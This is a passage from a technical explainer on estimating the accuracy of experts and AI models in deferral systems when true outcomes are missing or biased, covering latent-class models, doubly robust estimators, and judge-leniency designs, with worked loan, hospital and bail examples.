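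Here A is the probability of the experts' answers if the truth is yes. It is the product of the sensitivity for each expert who answered yes and (1 − sensitivity) for each who answered no. B is the corresponding probability if the truth is no. When the analyst returns to step 2, each case counts as a yes with weight μ. An expert's sensitivity is then the sum of μ over the cases that expert called yes, divided by the sum of μ over all cases the expert judged.

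Suppose one expert who is 95% accurate answers yes, two who are 70% accurate answer no, the experts err independently, and half of all cases are yes. The probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if the correct label is yes and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is no, so the probability of yes is 78%. A majority vote would have given no. In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) describe this as a key weakness of majority voting, since two poor labellers who agree will outvote a good one. But when they varied the number of labellers, their skill, the number of possible labels and the sample size, the Dawid–Skene method had an advantage only under some conditions and in many cases made no major difference.

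Agreement alone can be enough to estimate experts' accuracy. Three experts can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and the shares of those patterns give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of yes cases. Two experts give only three numbers for five unknowns, which isn't enough. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if doctors use both in two populations with different rates of disease, and each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. There are then six numbers and six unknowns. With either method, the analyst also has to assume that the experts or tests do better than chance, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if they were all reliably wrong.

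### When experts make the same mistakes

Latent-class estimates in this standard form also require the experts' errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. The damage from breaking this assumption is easiest to see if each expert is equally accurate on yes cases and no cases. For each pair of experts, let e = 2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1. With independent errors, the accuracy a₁ of the first expert then satisfies

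(2a₁ − 1)² = e₁₂ × e₁₃ / e₂₃

If three independent experts are each 90% accurate, each pair agrees on 82% of cases. Every e is then 0.64, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 90% for each expert.

Now suppose Experts 1 and 2 trained under the same teacher and make exactly the same mistakes. All three are still 90% accurate. Experts 1 and 2 agree on every case, and each agrees with Expert 3 on 82%. The formula now gives Experts 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and Expert 3 an accuracy of 82%. The estimates fit the observed answers perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the error.

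This matters for deferral systems because an evaluator with only two experts may count the AI model as a third. If the model learned from Expert 1's labels, it will share many of Expert 1's mistakes. The calculation will then overestimate the accuracy of both and underestimate that of Expert 2, whose errors are independent of theirs.

Disagreement between experts sets a minimum for their average error rate. When two experts give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 18% of cases has an average error rate of at least 9%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both experts may be wrong on the same case. *Judicial Errors* uses the successive stages of Canadian refugee appeals to estimate that decision-makers disagree on at least 17% of appeals, a high rate given that the average approval rate is 14%.

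### Using a few verified cases

Detecting shared mistakes takes evidence that doesn't come from the same experts, such as a biopsy or a tax audit. A modest number of verified cases can help.

An analyst can use them to estimate the reference reader's accuracy r and then, if errors are independent, undo the distortion in everyone else's score:

a = (score − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If a model scores 86% against a reader who is 90% accurate, its corrected accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%. The correction is sensitive to errors in r, the reader's estimated accuracy. If sampling error in the verified sample had put r at 85%, the formula would give the model an accuracy of 101%.

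Verifying the cases where the model and the expert disagree is safer, because only those cases affect the difference in accuracy, as with the loans. A model that is 95% accurate and an expert who is 90% accurate disagree on 14% of cases if their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the analyst would verify about 140 and find the model right in about 95 and the expert right in about 45. The gap between those two counts gives the difference in accuracy on the 1,000 cases, whether or not the model and the expert make the same mistakes.

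Rating a whole staff is harder because each expert may have only a few verified cases. With five each, an expert who is right 90% of the time will score 60% or less about one time in twelve. Latent-class models are little help if each case goes to only one expert, as it does in most organisations. Kałuża and colleagues try to get round this by training a model on each expert's labels to predict how that expert would have judged cases they never saw. They add these simulated experts to the panel and report better results than majority voting and the usual estimation method on four public datasets. However, the human answers in these tests were generated randomly from the true labels, so the results are weak evidence about experts who share a blind spot.

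*Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* (Geva and Saar-Tsechansky, 2021) ranks experts from their past decisions alone, without true labels or review by colleagues. Across several datasets, its rankings were about as good as, or better than, those of the best alternative method. A ranking can help a manager decide whom to train, but a deferral rule has to compare an expert with a model, and knowing that an expert is the best of ten doesn't show whether they are right 95% or 65% of the time. Past decisions alone also can't reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

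Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*, tackle the harder task of estimating accuracy itself. Their method combines experts' many past decisions with the few verified ones. Experts typically handle separate sets of decisions, which rules out methods that pool several opinions on one case, according to the paper's earlier version, *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (2021). In an interview with Gallaga (*Picking the Right Doctor?*), Saar-Tsechansky cautions that the method's accuracy may vary between contexts. An organisation would therefore want to test it on its own verified cases before building a deferral rule on the estimates.

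*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies two decision-makers who may act strategically, in a setting where nobody sees what the rejected options would have produced. It proves that an evaluator can find out which of the two is better, but only by accepting worse decisions.

### Proxy labels

A label taken from a recorded event rather than an expert's opinion can still measure the wrong thing. Courts care whether a defendant commits another crime, but their records show only whether police arrested the defendant again. Guerdan and colleagues call the recorded variable a proxy, and use "outcome measurement error" for a systematic difference between the proxy and what decision-makers care about. They also discuss the cost of medical care as a proxy for medical need, and managers' reviews as a proxy for job performance.

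Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 released defendants, 40 of whom reoffend. Police catch 24 of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and only 12 in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. Measured against re-arrest records, an expert who judges every defendant correctly scores 84% in the first neighbourhood and 72% in the second, because the records list 16 and 28 reoffenders as law-abiding. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly scores 100% in both, but rates defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A deferral rule trained on re-arrest would give every case to the model. Every defendant has a recorded outcome, so a correction for selective labels wouldn't help.

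Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and others. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. In the example, the remaining concern is uneven policing. Few experiments have studied such concerns. Of the 72 studies of human–AI decision-making that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 assumed that the proxy and the real target were the same. They attribute the same assumption to Madras and colleagues' method of learning to defer.

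If an organisation has several proxies, it can train a model on one and test it on the others. A child-welfare agency, for example, might train on placement in foster care and then check the predictions against hospital admissions and repeat referrals. Good results on all of them are some evidence that the training proxy is sound. The evidence is weaker if the proxies share a flaw. Re-arrest and reconviction, for instance, both depend on whom the police catch. Guerdan and colleagues list latent-class models and the Hui–Walter approach among the other ways to handle measurement error, but flaws shared by proxies cause the same trouble for these methods as mistakes shared by experts.

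### Whether any reference label is objective

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. People choose the instruments, the categories and the labellers, and different choices would have produced different labels. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Experts don't provide a neutral standard, since radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results.

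Some tasks, however, have outcomes that anyone can verify later. A borrower repays or doesn't, whatever the loan officer thought. Högberg and colleagues could answer that someone still has to define a default, and that a limit of two months in arrears instead of three would have changed some labels in the Spanish loan data. But this doesn't bring back the problems with expert-made labels, because once the lender has fixed the definition, the label no longer depends on the opinion of the expert under test. That independence matters more for scoring a deferral system than whether the definition involved a choice.

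Later outcomes are often missing. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the result usually depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. The paper notes that expert answer keys are expensive and vary with the experts consulted, so they aren't an easy alternative.

For probability forecasts, an expert label can be fairer than the outcome. *WOMAC* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 5% that happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% was almost exactly right, but the squared error against the outcome is 0.88. Someone who said 50% would have an error of only 0.25. *WOMAC* proposes scoring everyone against an estimate drawn from the best forecasters. If that estimate is 4%, the errors become 0.0004 and 0.21, which puts the better forecaster ahead. The method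 still needs real outcomes to identify the best forecasters. Over thousands of loans, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so a bank can use repayment to measure how well an officer approves loans overall, but repayment is a poor guide to whether any single approval was a mistake.

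## Correcting for missing outcomes with recorded case information

A bank can judge its loan officer's approvals by whether the borrowers repaid. If ignorability and overlap hold, it can also use its records to estimate whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians have three standard ways to make that estimate.

### Three estimators of the same average

Let X be a case's recorded features and Y its outcome, and let D be 1 if Y is recorded, meaning the case is labelled, and 0 otherwise. The estimators use m(X), the average outcome among labelled cases with features X, and e(X), the propensity, which here is the chance that a case with features X is labelled.

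Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital and 200 of them report chest pain. Doctors test 160 of the 200 and find heart disease in 48. They test only 80 of the other 800 and find it in 4. The disease rate among tested patients is 52/240, or 22%.

Like Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias, an outcome model assigns every patient, tested or not, the average outcome among tested patients of the same kind. This gives an estimated 100 patients with heart disease (30% of 200 plus 5% of 800), a rate of 10% instead of 22%. In symbols, the estimate is the mean of m(X) over all patients. Ignorability allows the evaluator to use the average among labelled cases for everyone with the same features, and overlap ensures that there are labelled cases to average.

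Inverse propensity weighting uses only the recorded outcomes and counts each one 1/e(X) times. Doctors tested one in ten patients without chest pain, so each of those tests represents ten patients. The estimate is the mean of D · Y / e(X) over all patients. The sum here is 48/0.8 + 4/0.1, which is again 100 patients.

The two agree because the hospital can read both functions off a table with two large groups. Real records may have hundreds of features and hardly two identical cases, so the evaluator has to fit a statistical model for m and another for e, and either may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

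estimate = mean of [ m(X) + D/e(X) · (Y − m(X)) ]

It starts from the outcome model's prediction for every case. It then measures how far those predictions miss on the labelled cases, and weights the misses by 1/e(X) so that they represent everyone. Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives patients without chest pain a 15% risk instead of 5%, or the propensity model wrongly says that doctors tested 20% of them instead of 10%:

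| Estimated patients with heart disease | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outcome model wrong | 180 | 100 | 100 |
| Propensity model wrong | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 180 | 80 | 140 |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 12 sick people among the 80 tested patients without chest pain, but doctors found 4. Each tested patient represents ten people, so the excess of 8 becomes 80, and subtracting it corrects 180 to 100. In the third row, the predictions are right on average, so the errors cancel regardless of how they are weighted.

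The general result follows from one line of algebra. Write m̂ and ê for the fitted models, and m and e for the true functions. Under ignorability, the error of the combined estimator in a large sample is

error = mean of [ (1 − e(X)/ê(X)) · (m̂(X) − m(X)) ]

The first factor is zero for every case if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero for every case if the outcome model is right. When both models are wrong, the combined estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, and in the last row of the table it is further from the truth than the estimate from the weights alone. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) proposes a remedy. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) gives the more basic warning that observed data alone provide no strongly robust estimate of the average for people whose outcomes are missing.

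Because the two errors multiply, the combined estimator also works well with machine-learning methods, which can fit complicated patterns but need many cases to do so accurately. With 10,000 cases, two models each off by about 0.1 produce an error of about 0.01, which is comparable to the ordinary sampling error of an average. The evaluator can then report a valid confidence interval, provided each model makes predictions only for cases it wasn't fitted on. Evaluators usually ensure this by cross-fitting, in which they split the data, fit the models on one part, apply them to the other, and then swap the parts. Kennedy (2022) reviews the theory behind such corrections in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*.

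### An early application to child-welfare screening

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied the combined estimator to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. They wanted to know how likely someone was to report the same family again within six months if nobody investigated the first call. Every call has a recorded outcome, but for investigated families that outcome followed an investigation, which may have reduced the risk. D is therefore 1 for the calls that workers screened out.

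The researchers compared a model trained on all calls with one trained only on screened-out calls. The first looked better when scored against the recorded outcomes, and the two looked equally good on screened-out calls alone. The second did better in the doubly robust evaluation, because the first underestimated the risk for families whom an investigation had helped. Other measures need only a small change to the formula. For example, Coston and colleagues estimate sensitivity by summing the bracketed term over the cases that the model flagged and dividing by its sum over all cases.

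A further evaluation used 100,000 simulated cases in which intervention removed 90% of the risk. Without intervention, 40% of cases would have ended badly, but only 17% did in the records. Evaluation on the recorded outcomes again favoured the wrong model, and the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. The outcome model and the model used for the weights both had the correct form, so either alone would also have given the right answer in a large enough sample. The result is therefore good evidence for correcting the evaluation, but it does not test whether the doubly robust method still works when one of those two models is wrong.

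The correct decision on each real call is unknown, so Coston and colleagues checked the models against which children the agency later placed outside the home. At the agency's actual investigation rate, about half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly half of the children who were later placed, while the other model would have flagged 73% of them for investigation. This check assumes that social workers judge risk competently, as the researchers acknowledge.

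They think ignorability may be reasonable here because the records cover most of what call screeners use, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. Guerdan and colleagues, who also include Coston, give callers' descriptions over the phone as an example of information that a social worker can consider but a model can't. The ratings probably capture some of what callers describe. An organisation that wants to use these methods later has good reason to have its experts record such ratings now.

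The correction can also be used to evaluate a model at a new site. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, multiply each labelled case's weight by how much more common such cases are at the new site. They took patient records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions, simulated the outcomes so that the truth was known, and trained a model at one hospital to use at three others with different patients. Their doubly robust estimator had the least bias. Methods that corrected only for missing labels or only for the change of hospital could be very inaccurate. This use of the correction also assumes that patients with the same recorded features face the same risk at both hospitals.

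### Classifiers that decline to answer

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, use the same estimator for a different kind of missing data. An abstaining classifier is a model that may decline to answer. In their main example, two image-recognition services offer free versions that abstain on some images and paid versions that never do. A customer wants to use the free versions to find out which paid version is better.

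The counterfactual score is a classifier's expected score if it had not been allowed to abstain. The usual measure, the average score on the cases it answered, overstates the performance of a classifier that abstains on cases it handles poorly. To estimate the counterfactual score, let D be 1 when the classifier answers and let Y be the score of its answer.

Ignorability is much easier to defend here than with a human decision-maker. Whether the classifier abstains depends only on the input, and the classifier has no access to the correct labels of cases it wasn't trained on. As long as the test data are independent of the training data, abstention is unrelated to the score among cases with the same input. A customer who doesn't know what data a service was trained on can use private test data, such as a hospital's own patient records.

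In a simulation with 2,000 cases, the two classifiers had counterfactual scores of 0.86 and 0.74. On only the cases they answered, they scored 0.86 and 0.81, a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.12. Choe and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference. A valid interval should miss it about 5% of the time.

| Method used to fit m and e | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Combined |
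|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Super learner (a blend of several methods) | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the super learner, the combined intervals were also half as wide as those from weights alone. But the linear models were too simple for both m and e, and the combined intervals based on them never contained the true value. Those intervals were narrower than the valid ones, so their width did not indicate the error.

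The researchers also used 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, where they could look up the hidden answers. Two of the three comparisons were between classifiers that shared the same underlying model and differed only in when they abstained, and both intervals correctly included zero. In the third, the true difference was −0.029, just inside the interval of −0.051 to −0.028.

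The weak point is the overlap requirement, that every kind of input has some chance of getting an answer from the model. In Choe and colleagues' tests, the intervals began to miss the true value too often once the smallest chance fell below 20%. Most deferral rules don't meet this requirement because they compare a score with a threshold, and the model answers every case on one side and defers every case on the other. The propensity, or chance of an answer, is then 0 for every deferred case, and the model could be arbitrarily bad on those cases without any sign of it in the answers it gave. One of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used fixed thresholds and still gave the right result, which Choe and colleagues explain by noting that the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and did about equally well on them.

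One suggestion is for auditors to require vendors to answer every kind of input with some minimum probability. Auditors could also drop the inputs that never get an answer, but the result then applies only to the remaining inputs. Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for deferral systems and instead compare cases near the threshold.

An organisation that can run its model on the deferred cases is missing only the expert's answers on the cases the model kept. If the cases have reference labels, the same estimator applies, with D set to 1 for deferred cases and Y set to 1 when the expert is right. A deferral rule that uses only recorded features satisfies ignorability by construction, but a fixed threshold leaves no overlap. If the rule also sent a random 5% of the model's cases to the expert, each of those would get a weight of 20, and the expert's accuracy on the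 model's cases could be estimated.

### The loan example under ignorability

The evaluator at the bank should fill in the missing default outcomes first and then score each system against the completed table. If Y were instead defined as 1 when the officer is right, every estimator would return 90%, the misleading figure from the labelled cases, since the officer is right on 90% of labelled applications in both groups. The correction would fail because whether the officer is right depends on the officer's decision as well as on the applicant, and ignorability covers only the applicant.

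Among approved applicants, 10% defaulted in each group. Under ignorability, 10% of refused applicants would also have defaulted, which means 6 of the 60 in Group A and 20 of the 200 in Group B. The Group A estimate is correct, but the Group B estimate should be 120 because the officer refused those applicants based on the unrecorded cue.

| System | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Estimated earnings | True earnings |
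|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 69.2% | 79.2% | $29,600 | $29,600 |
| Team | 74.0% | 84.0% | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Model | 90.0% | 80.0% | $40,000 | −$20,000 |

The comparison between the team and the officer is correct even though both figures are 10 points too low. The gap is 4.8 points in either column because the two systems differ only in Group A. The comparison with the model is badly wrong. The bank would conclude that approving everyone beats the team by 16 points, when it is actually 4 points worse and loses money.

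This error isn't peculiar to the numbers in the example. Suppose that an expert's approval is what reveals the outcome, as in lending, and take the applicants with features X. Under ignorability, the expert's accuracy on them is

e(X) · (1 − m(X)) + (1 − e(X)) · m(X)

where m(X) is the default rate. This is a weighted average of two numbers, the accuracy of approving all these applicants and the accuracy of refusing them all. It can't exceed the larger of the two. In Group B it gives the officer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the score of someone who tosses a coin, when the officer's true accuracy there is 75%. A model that always picks the likelier answer would do at least as well as the expert on every kind of case, so an evaluation of this sort could never find that deferring to the expert improves on the best possible model.

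Ignorability assumes that the expert's private information has no value for predicting the outcome, yet this information, which a model couldn't learn, is a main reason to have a deferral system. The expert might still beat the bank's present model by making better use of the recorded features, but a better model could learn to do the same.

Shen and colleagues think the assumptions needed to recover missing outcomes for cardiac-arrest patients are hard to justify, because doctors may base decisions to limit treatment partly on bedside factors that nobody measured.

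Recording the cue may not be enough either. If the officer refused every applicant in Group B who showed the cue, the bank will have no outcomes for those applicants even if it records the cue. Ignorability would then hold, but overlap would fail. An evaluator who doubts ignorability can report a range of accuracies instead of one figure. Training a deferral rule with these weights also relies on ignorability.

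### Checks on the weights

Practitioners can't use the records to test ignorability, but Ulichney and Coston describe overlap as partly testable. A practitioner can begin by checking the distribution of estimated propensities for values close to zero. Counting the labels in each group also helps, because a smooth statistical model may estimate a propensity of 3% for a group with no labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* notes that the data can reveal groups with no labels and groups in which every label is the same.

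Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases whose decision was nearly certain, since the worker already knows what to do with them. This makes sense for a tool that advises a worker on the remaining cases. But team accuracy also includes the removed cases, and an expert who is certain about them may still be wrong.

A second check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

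effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 240 tested patients in the hospital example have weights of 1.25 or 10, and these unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 121. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports the effective sample size beside its doubly robust estimates. Using labels for a random 10% of its 5,000 prompts reduced the effective sample size to 492 and widened the 95% interval from 4.4 points to 11.8.

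Very large weights make an estimate unstable. In the hospital example, one extra diagnosis among the patients without chest pain adds ten people to the estimated number with the disease. Many analysts therefore truncate the weights at some maximum. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size from 121 to 160, but the tested patients without chest pain then stand for 400 people instead of 800. The estimated disease rate falls from 10% to 8% if the analyst still divides by 1,000 patients, and rises to 13.3% if the analyst divides by the new total weight of 600. Reporting the result under several caps is useful because a large change between them means that the result depends on a handful of cases.

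A large disagreement among the three estimators suggests that at least one of the fitted models is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all three rely on ignorability. Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and the chance of a label. Every estimator they tried became more biased as the variable's influence grew. Their own estimator was among the best when the influence was mild or moderate, but none did well when it was strong.

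The loan records would pass all of these checks. The propensities are 0.9 and 0.5, the 740 labels have an effective sample size of 682, and no weight exceeds 2, so a cap of 5 or 10 changes nothing. Yet all three estimators give 100 defaults among the 1,000 applicants, when the true number is 200. Collecting more applications of the same kind would make the bank more confident in its estimate without reducing the error.

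## Using differences between decision-makers as a natural experiment

Some loan officers at a bank approve more applicants than others. If the bank assigns applications at random, lenient and strict officers receive the same mix of applicants, even in characteristics that the records leave out. The lenient officers approve some people whom the strict ones would have refused, and the bank finds out whether they repay. These outcomes help fill the gap in the strict officers' records, even if both groups act on unrecorded information. Courts and hospitals that assign cases by rota often come close to random assignment without intending an experiment.

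### Contraction

The contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* compares a model with a strict decision-maker at the same approval rate. For loans, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Take all the cases that went to the most lenient officer.
2. Set aside the ones that officer refused, since they have no outcomes.
3. Rank the approved cases by the model's predicted risk.
4. Refuse the riskiest of them until the approval rate falls to the strict officer's.
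5. Count the defaults among the loans that remain, and divide by all the cases from step 1.

Suppose the lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, of whom 9 default, and the strict officer approves 70 of 100, of whom 6 default. The model refuses the 20 it rates riskiest of the lenient officer's 90. If 5 of the 9 defaulters are among those 20, the failure rate is 4 per 100 applicants, compared with the strict officer's 6. All 70 remaining loans have recorded outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate any. Refusing 20 of the 90 at random would have left 7 defaulters on average.

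Random assignment also turns these failure rates into differences in accuracy. Let T be the number of people per 100 who would default if approved. A decision-maker with A approvals and F defaults makes A − F correct approvals and T − F correct refusals, so

correct decisions = A + T − 2F

Nobody knows T, but it is the same for every officer and cancels out of any comparison. With the earlier payoffs of $100 for a repaid loan and −$500 for a default, the results are:

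| Who decides | Approved | Defaults | Correct decisions | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 90 | 9 | 72 + T | $3,600 |
| Strict officer | 70 | 6 | 58 + T | $3,400 |
| Lenient officer, then model | 70 | 4 | 62 + T | $4,600 |

The model's 20 refusals make the bank $1,000 better off than the lenient officer alone, but they reduce accuracy by 10 points because 15 of the 20 people would have repaid. A lower failure rate means higher accuracy only when the approval rates are equal, so contraction matches those rates.

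The label on the last row matters because the lenient officer had already refused 10 applicants before the model ranked the rest, and those refusals are counted as the model's. A model working alone might have approved 4 of the 10, and the outcomes for those 4 are missing. Contraction therefore evaluates an officer and a model working in sequence. It measures the model's own performance well only if the lenient officer refuses few people or the model would have refused the same ones. A bank could use this sequence, but the officer would have to review every application, which a deferral system is meant to avoid.

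Contraction can't evaluate any rule that approves more than 90% of applicants. That excludes the model in the loan example that approves everyone.

Cases must also be assigned to decision-makers at random, at least among cases with the same recorded features. Many fraud teams instead send difficult cases to senior analysts, and a deferral system that routes cases to specialists does the same by design. An evaluator can check whether officers' caseloads have similar recorded features and can compare officers within the same branch and shift. Caseloads that match on recorded features may still differ in unrecorded ones, so an organisation should randomise assignment if it can.

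The method uses only the most lenient officer's cases, which limits the sample size. If the strict officer has 6 defaults per 100 and the model has 4, then with 100 cases each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in the strict officer's favour to 8 in the model's. The interval would exclude zero only with roughly 900 cases each.

### Bail decisions in New York

In a far larger study, Kleinberg and others (2018) examined New York City bail decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age to predict who would fail to appear in court if released, which is the risk that judges are supposed to consider under New York law.

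Their simplest finding needs no correction for missing outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Judges therefore released many people who were predictably high-risk, but this doesn't show that the algorithm would do better overall, because judges may also have been right to detain people whom the algorithm would release.

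The researchers used the near-random assignment of judges to cases to compare the algorithm with the judges. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency, took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth, and let the algorithm choose whom else to detain. For the same increase in detention, the algorithm prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges did.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm would have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no increase in detention, or detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. It releases some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The figures therefore depend on ignorability and are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups of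 judges.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi extended contraction to immigration enforcement. Detainees were assigned nearly at random to prisons, which differed in how many people they released.

### Assignment as an instrumental variable

Chen and colleagues regard contraction as a heuristic and put the same idea on a formal footing. They treat the identity of the decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

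- Relevance: among cases with the same recorded features, different officers have different approval rates.
- Independence: among those cases, which officer gets a case is unrelated to the unrecorded features and to the true outcome.
- Exclusion: the officer affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether there is one.

They also assume overlap, for unrecorded features as well as recorded ones.

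Random assignment guarantees independence, and relevance is easy to check. Chen and colleagues say exclusion holds automatically, because the decision and the true label determine the recorded label. But in their notation, each case has a single true label, whoever approves it. An officer who offers easier repayment terms or phones borrowers before a payment is due may prevent some defaults. The same applicant would then have different outcomes with different officers, even if applications were assigned at random.

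Under these conditions, the records usually fix the default rate only within a range. The lenient officer saw 9 defaults and refused 10 people, so the rate among all applicants is somewhere between 9% and 19%. The strict officer saw 6 and refused 30, which allows anything from 6% to 36%. Both officers drew from the same pool, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 9% to 19%. With many officers, and for applicants with features x,

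lower limit = the largest value, over officers, of P(approved and defaulted)

upper limit = the smallest value, over officers, of P(approved and defaulted) + P(refused)

where each probability is for applicants with features x who went to that officer. Chen and colleagues prove that these limits are tight, meaning that any value between them is consistent with the records and the assumptions. The range can't be wider than the most lenient officer's refusal rate. Researchers can also derive ranges without an instrument, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* does, but a second officer can make them much narrower.

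In the loan example, suppose the bank had sent another 400 applicants, chosen at random from the Group B pool, to a more lenient colleague, who approved 380, of whom 125 defaulted. The original officer's records are consistent with any Group B default rate from 5% to 55%. The colleague's records narrow this range to 31.25–36.25%, which contains the true rate of 35%. This rules out the 10% that the evaluator assumed under ignorability, even though the loan records passed every check on the weights.

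The narrower range is also enough to show which system is better. Between 105 and 125 of the 200 people the original officer refused in Group B would have defaulted. The team is therefore between 1 and 5 points more accurate than the model that approves everyone (the true difference is 4 points). The model would lose between $11,000 and $23,000 (the true loss is $20,000). A colleague who approved only 280 of the 400 people would have left a range of 30 points, which is too wide to show which system was more accurate.

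An exact figure requires another assumption. With two officers, the formula that Chen and colleagues use becomes

default rate = (difference in defaults) / (difference in approvals)

For the lenient and strict officers, this gives (9 − 6) / (90 − 70), or 15%. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, 15% is the default rate among the 20 people only the lenient officer would approve. The formula gives the default rate for all applicants only if those 20 are typical of all applicants.

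Chen and colleagues call the condition "no unmeasured common effect modifiers". Among cases with the same recorded features, it says that the size of the gap between officers' approval rates must be uncorrelated with the risk of a bad outcome. They prove that the formula is right exactly when this condition holds, and give three situations in which it does:

- The records contain everything that helps to predict the outcome.
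- The unrecorded facts that influence decisions are independent of the ones that influence outcomes.
- Every officer responds to the unrecorded facts in the same way, and officers differ only by a fixed amount in the probability of approval. For example, the lenient officer might be 20 points more likely to approve an applicant whatever the applicant's manner in the interview.

They consider these restrictions too strong for many real settings, and the loan example supports their view. In Group B, the formula gives (125 − 20) / (380 − 200), or 58%, far above the true 35%, because the two officers disagree mostly about applicants with the worrying cue, who are much riskier than the rest of the group. An evaluator who had also computed the range would notice the mistake, since 58% is well outside 31.25% to 36.25%. This alone is a good reason to compute both, although an answer inside the range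 may still be wrong.

### Training a model on a range of risks

A developer can train a classifier even when each applicant's risk is known only within a range. Chen and colleagues choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best possible prediction. Suppose an applicant's chance of default is between 40% and 70%. If the classifier predicts repayment and the true chance is 70%, it is wrong 70% of the time, while predicting default would be wrong only 30% of the time, so the excess is 40 points. If it predicts default and the true chance is 40%, the excess is only 20 points, so predicting default is safer.

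The training label for these applicants is therefore "default", with a weight equal to the difference between the two excesses, 0.2. Applicants whose chance of default is between 10% and 20% get the label "repay" with a weight of 0.8, because predicting default could be badly wrong and predicting repayment couldn't be. In symbols, with limits l and u,

w = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

where the sign of w gives the label and its size gives the weight. The developer estimates l and u by regression, using cross-fitting, and then trains any standard classifier that accepts weighted examples. If the developer is willing to assume point identification, the same procedure works with the estimated risk in place of the range. Chen and colleagues also extend it to outcomes with more than two classes.

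Their main experiment used 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known repayment. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one to each application at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers "refused". The officers' decisions depended on an external risk score and on a hidden variable, which the researchers built from the part of repayment that the recorded features couldn't predict. They repeated the experiment 50 times at three strengths of the hidden variable and measured accuracy on applications with all outcomes restored.

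Inverse propensity weighting did about as well as no correction, as expected when ignorability fails. The methods that used the officers' identities did better, and their advantage grew with the influence of the hidden variable. Training on ranges worked best, even in the version of the experiment where the exact formula was valid. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the exact formula divides one estimated covariance by another, which is unstable when officers' approval rates are similar.

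These results are encouraging about the algorithm but are weaker evidence about real officers. All ten simulated officers gave the hidden variable the same weight and differed only in how they used the external score, so none was better than another at reading applicants. The applications had also all been approved in real life, so even the "complete" data lacked applicants the original lender had rejected.

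### Extrapolating to a decision-maker who approves everyone

A decision-maker who approved every applicant would have no missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate the failure rate such a decision-maker would see, although none exists. They plot each decision-maker's failure rate among approved cases against the approval rate, fit a line, and extend it to an approval rate of 100%.

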